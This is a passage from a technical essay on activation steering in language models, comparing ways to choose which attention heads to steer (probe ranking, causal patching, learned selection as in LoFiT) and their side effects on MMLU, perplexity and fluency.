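The result doesn't transfer directly, because editing weights and adding vectors are different operations. In simplified form, ROME changes an MLP matrix W to W + vkᵀ, so that for an input x

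(W + vkᵀ)x = Wx + (k · x)v

The edit adds v in proportion to how well the input matches k, a vector that represents the subject. Prompts about other subjects should barely change. Steering adds αv whatever the prompt is about, so a badly chosen location could do more damage.

ROME also optimises v for the desired answer at whichever layer it edits, which helps it succeed at almost any layer. A difference in means isn't optimised this way, so it can't compensate for a poor location. ReFT's trained edits also depended less on the choice of heads.

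Causal tracing and ROME also have different aims, since tracing restores the true answer and ROME usually inserts a false one. GCM's patches and difference-in-means steering both push the model towards the contrasting response. When Hase and colleagues made the editing task as similar to tracing as possible, by editing the model to give the true answer to a noisy prompt, tracing explained an additional 3% of the variance, which is statistically significant but too little to help choose a layer. Matching the measurement to the intervention therefore helps, but it doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

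### Steering every head

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues added the difference in means to all heads at α = 1 and compared the results with steering selected heads at higher strengths. On some models and tasks, the two methods had about the same success on the original 50 prompts. Steering all heads also worked on new prompts in some cases, but it sometimes made replies less fluent or less relevant.

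Steering every head can work because, at α = 1, it moves each head's average activation on a prompt for prose to its average on a prompt for verse. Doing this at every token of the prompt comes close to swapping the instruction. Although the intervention changes every head, it moves each one only to a value that it often takes anyway.

The edit can still overshoot, because heads in later layers respond to the steered heads in earlier layers and have already moved part of the way towards verse when the edit adds the full difference. This overshoot may explain some of the harm to fluency, and it would get worse at higher strengths.

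### Do fewer heads mean fewer side effects?

People who steer a few heads usually expect the rest of the model's behaviour to stay the same. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues checked this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. As expected, scores fell as they raised the strength or steered more heads. But across the methods of choosing heads, better steering was associated with lower MMLU scores, and the causal variants that found the smallest effective sets tended to reduce accuracy the most. Steering all heads at α = 1 worked well on the original prompts, with very little loss of accuracy on MMLU.

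The number of heads is therefore a poor measure of how much an intervention disturbs the model. If every head's steering vector is one unit long, steering 80 of Qwen's 1,600 heads at α = 5 adds vectors with a total length of 400 units, while steering all of them at α = 1 adds 1,600. Steering every head makes a total change four times as large, but it moves each head by only the normal difference between the two kinds of prompt. Steering 80 heads moves each of them five times as far, and later layers may then respond in ways they never do on real text.

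The MMLU comparison varies both the number of heads and the steering strength, because the small sets needed high strengths and the full set used a low one, so it doesn't show that steering few heads is inherently harmful. A fair test would tune each method to the same success rate, say 80%, and then compare the damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) takes a step in this direction for layers by adjusting the strength for the size of the residual stream, since the same α has less effect on a larger stream.

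A model's MMLU score may also fall because steering it to refuse harmless requests makes it refuse to answer the test questions, even if its knowledge is intact. This can't be the whole explanation, because steering all heads succeeded without the same drop in score.

MMLU can miss serious damage, too. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) steered two models towards six personas, including "evil" and "humorous", and had a judge model rate the coherence of their replies. Except for the hallucination persona, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the replies had become incoherent. A model can apparently still answer multiple-choice questions correctly when it can no longer write coherently, so the small MMLU loss from steering all heads doesn't show whether the steered model's long replies were any good.

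The same study offers some of the best evidence for steering few heads. In each model, Izawa and colleagues picked the three heads in a single layer whose outputs contributed most to that layer's persona vector. They plotted persona strength against coherence over a range of steering strengths. Steering the three heads brought out the persona with less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream. This largely avoids the problem of unequal strengths, because it compares the loss of coherence for a given effect. It doesn't support causal ranking in particular, since they chose the heads by the geometry of their activations.

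Tallini and colleagues measured both MMLU and perplexity, and the two give different impressions. Their method, LocUS, picks heads whose outputs resemble a combination of the final matrix's vectors for concept-related words, such as insults for toxicity, and restricts each head's steering vector to those word directions. The table shows their results for reducing toxicity in a Mistral model.

| Where they steered | Toxicity | MMLU (%) | Perplexity |
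|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.237 | 62.0 | 7.2 |
| Every layer | 0.060 | 61.4 | 8.2 |
| Heads chosen by probes (ITI) | 0.102 | 61.6 | 8.1 |
| 42 heads chosen by LocUS | 0.003 | 61.2 | 13.0 |
| LocUS heads, restricted directions | 0.020 | 62.1 | 8.2 |

Steering 42 heads almost eliminated toxicity, but it raised perplexity far more than steering every layer did. Tallini and colleagues scaled each version to give roughly the same total push as an edit at every layer. They had to multiply the vectors for the 42 heads by 29.4, while the edit at every layer would have needed a factor of 2, which helps explain the higher perplexity. Restricting the directions brought perplexity back down to 8.2 and kept most of the reduction in toxicity. In this example, the vectors added to the heads mattered as much for side effects as the choice of heads.

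The full LocUS method beat steering every layer on eight of nine combinations of model and task, with almost identical MMLU scores. Its perplexity was higher on eight of the nine and equal on the other. Since the steering strength was chosen separately for each method, some of LocUS's advantage may come from disturbing the model more.

Steering every layer has no consistent advantage either. *First-Order Steering* (2026), which derives its vectors from changes to a model's weights, found that steering all layers instead of one helped in some models but not in others. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) compared steering all layers with steering only those picked out by activation patching, in models that generate audio. When both preserved the original sound equally well, steering only the selected layers changed the audio more in the intended way. With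 one difference-in-means method, listeners preferred the audio from steering the selected layers 47% of the time and the audio from steering all layers 15%. The advantage didn't hold for every steering method, and these are layers of audio models, so the result is only indirect evidence about heads in a language model.

### Several concepts at once

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that steering may work without a careful choice of heads in their tasks because each task flips a single variable: whether the request is harmful, what the user thinks of the haiku, or which style the instruction asks for. They expect the choice to matter more for controlling several concepts at once, or a finer concept that the model represents only weakly, but they didn't test this.

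Choosing heads could plausibly help when steering several behaviours at once, because steering vectors for different concepts can interfere. Suppose the vector for caution is (1, 0) and the vector for brevity is (−0.6, 0.8), each of length one. Their sum, (0.4, 0.8), extends only 0.4 units along each original direction, so each behaviour gets 40% of the intended push. If different heads control caution and brevity, steering each set with its own vector would avoid adding the two vectors inside the same head.

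But all heads write into the same residual stream, so two steering vectors applied to separate heads still add up there. Using separate heads would help only if the heads write in directions that interfere less, or if the layers in between process the two signals separately.

Recent work on steering several behaviours at once mostly tries to reduce interference by changing the vectors or their strengths. *ORBIT* (2026) attributes the failure of simple sums to the geometry of the directions and instead rotates activations in separate subspaces. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) trains one classifier on all the behaviours and steers along its gradients. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) learns a vector for each attribute and a single function that applies them together. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual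 Gates* (2026) keeps the directions fixed and trains gates that adjust the strength of each one while the others are active. Across nine models, nine languages and 14 behaviours, the gates worked better than constant strengths. If adjusting the strengths removes most of the interference, choosing separate heads may add little. There seems to be no study that steers two or more concepts and varies only the choice of heads.

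The closest test is in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which steers models to follow the instruction that should take priority when instructions conflict. It selects heads by their direct contribution to the output token's score. Steering a random half of the heads worked worse than steering the selected ones, and steering the heads that the ranking left out worked even worse, in some settings worse than no steering. Ranking by the full gradient, which includes effects through later layers, gave about the same results as the simpler score. The choice of heads clearly mattered on this harder task, but the steering had only one goal, so the result isn't evidence about controlling several concepts.

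### Learning which heads to edit

Training can choose the heads as well as the vectors. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, do this in two stages, with the model's own weights frozen. First, they give every head a list of scaling factors, A, one for each number in its activation:

a_new = (1 + A) ⊙ a

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other. Training adjusts A to make the correct answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps most of the factors near zero. The method then selects the heads with the largest A overall. The second stage discards the scaling factors and trains one vector for each selected head, which the model adds to that head's activation at every token.

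Yin and colleagues tested the selection by training vectors in the same way for heads chosen by other rules. They used three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and three tasks: TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, MQuAKE (reasoning from an imagined change to a fact) and CLUTRR (working out how two people in a story are related). Most of the rules selected 3% of the heads. The table gives accuracies averaged over the models, calculated from the paper's results. The top row is ordinary ITI, which uses a difference in means instead of a trained vector.

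| Heads and vectors | TruthfulQA (%) | MQuAKE (%) | CLUTRR (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe-ranked heads, difference in means | 31.9 | 41.4 | 69.4 | 47.6 |
| Random heads, trained vectors | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
| Probe-ranked heads, trained vectors | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Learned heads, trained vectors | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |

Training the vectors for ITI's heads added 24 points, while replacing random heads with learned ones added only 4. Even random heads with trained vectors did far better than ITI's chosen heads without trained vectors. Head selection helps, but the quality of the vector matters much more in these tests. The 24-point gap may partly reflect a weak baseline, since Yin and colleagues ran ITI at the same strength, α = 15, in every setting.

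The benefit of choosing heads also varies by task. On TruthfulQA, learned heads beat random ones by more than six points on average. Using heads learned for a different task lowered the score there by up to ten points, and in one model those heads did worse than random ones. On CLUTRR, random heads did almost as well as learned ones and better than probe-ranked ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that CLUTRR is easy enough for a model to learn from many different heads.

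A method called RED trains scaling factors and vectors throughout the model, without selecting heads. When LoFiT used 10% of the heads, the two methods' average accuracy differed by about one point or less in each model, although LoFiT trained about one-twentieth as many parameters. LoFiT's accuracy levelled off once it used 10–20% of the heads. Selection therefore made the edit much smaller but not clearly more accurate.

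It may also have protected other abilities. A Llama 2 chat model scored 40.3% on MMLU before training on TruthfulQA, 40.5% after training with LoFiT, and 35.4% after training with RED. But as in the GCM results, the number of places edited doesn't predict the damage by itself. ITI also edits few heads, and it lowered the score to 37.3%, while LoRA, which adjusts weights in every attention head, left it at 41.0%.

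LoFiT didn't test heads ranked by patching, so it can't show whether learning finds better heads than causal mediation does. Yin and colleagues also used short contexts and responses, and they caution that long-form generation may depend on different heads.

### What each option costs

The four ways of deciding where to steer need different data and leave the user with different settings to tune.

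| Option | Data needed | Work before steering | Control | Side effects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | Examples with and without the behaviour | Averages only | Strength | Little MMLU loss at α = 1, uneven effects on fluency and relevance |
| Probe-ranked heads | Labelled texts, which needn't be paired | One run per text and a small probe per head | Strength and number of heads | Some MMLU loss in LoFiT's test of ITI |
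| Patching-ranked heads | Matched prompts with a response to each | Patching every head, or a gradient estimate | Strength and number of heads | MMLU loss tended to rise with steering success |
| Learned heads | Examples of the desired output | Two rounds of training | Number of heads and training settings | No MMLU loss in LoFiT's test |

Attribution patching can rank heads causally in about 150 passes for 50 pairs of prompts. LoFiT used 134 to 326 training examples for its main tasks and ran on a single 48 GB GPU. With 300 examples and five epochs per stage, training takes about 3,000 forward and backward passes. That is still a modest amount of computation, but someone has to supply the correct answers for the training examples.

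Finding a good strength can take more work than ranking the heads. Testing one ranking across GCM's whole grid means generating and judging 6,000 replies, while steering all heads at the same ten strengths takes only 500. A practitioner who already has the matched prompts can try steering all heads first, checking the fluency of long replies as well as the MMLU score. If this damages the text, the practitioner can reuse the prompts for attribution patching and run the larger search to look for a smaller set of heads that gives the same effect with less damage.
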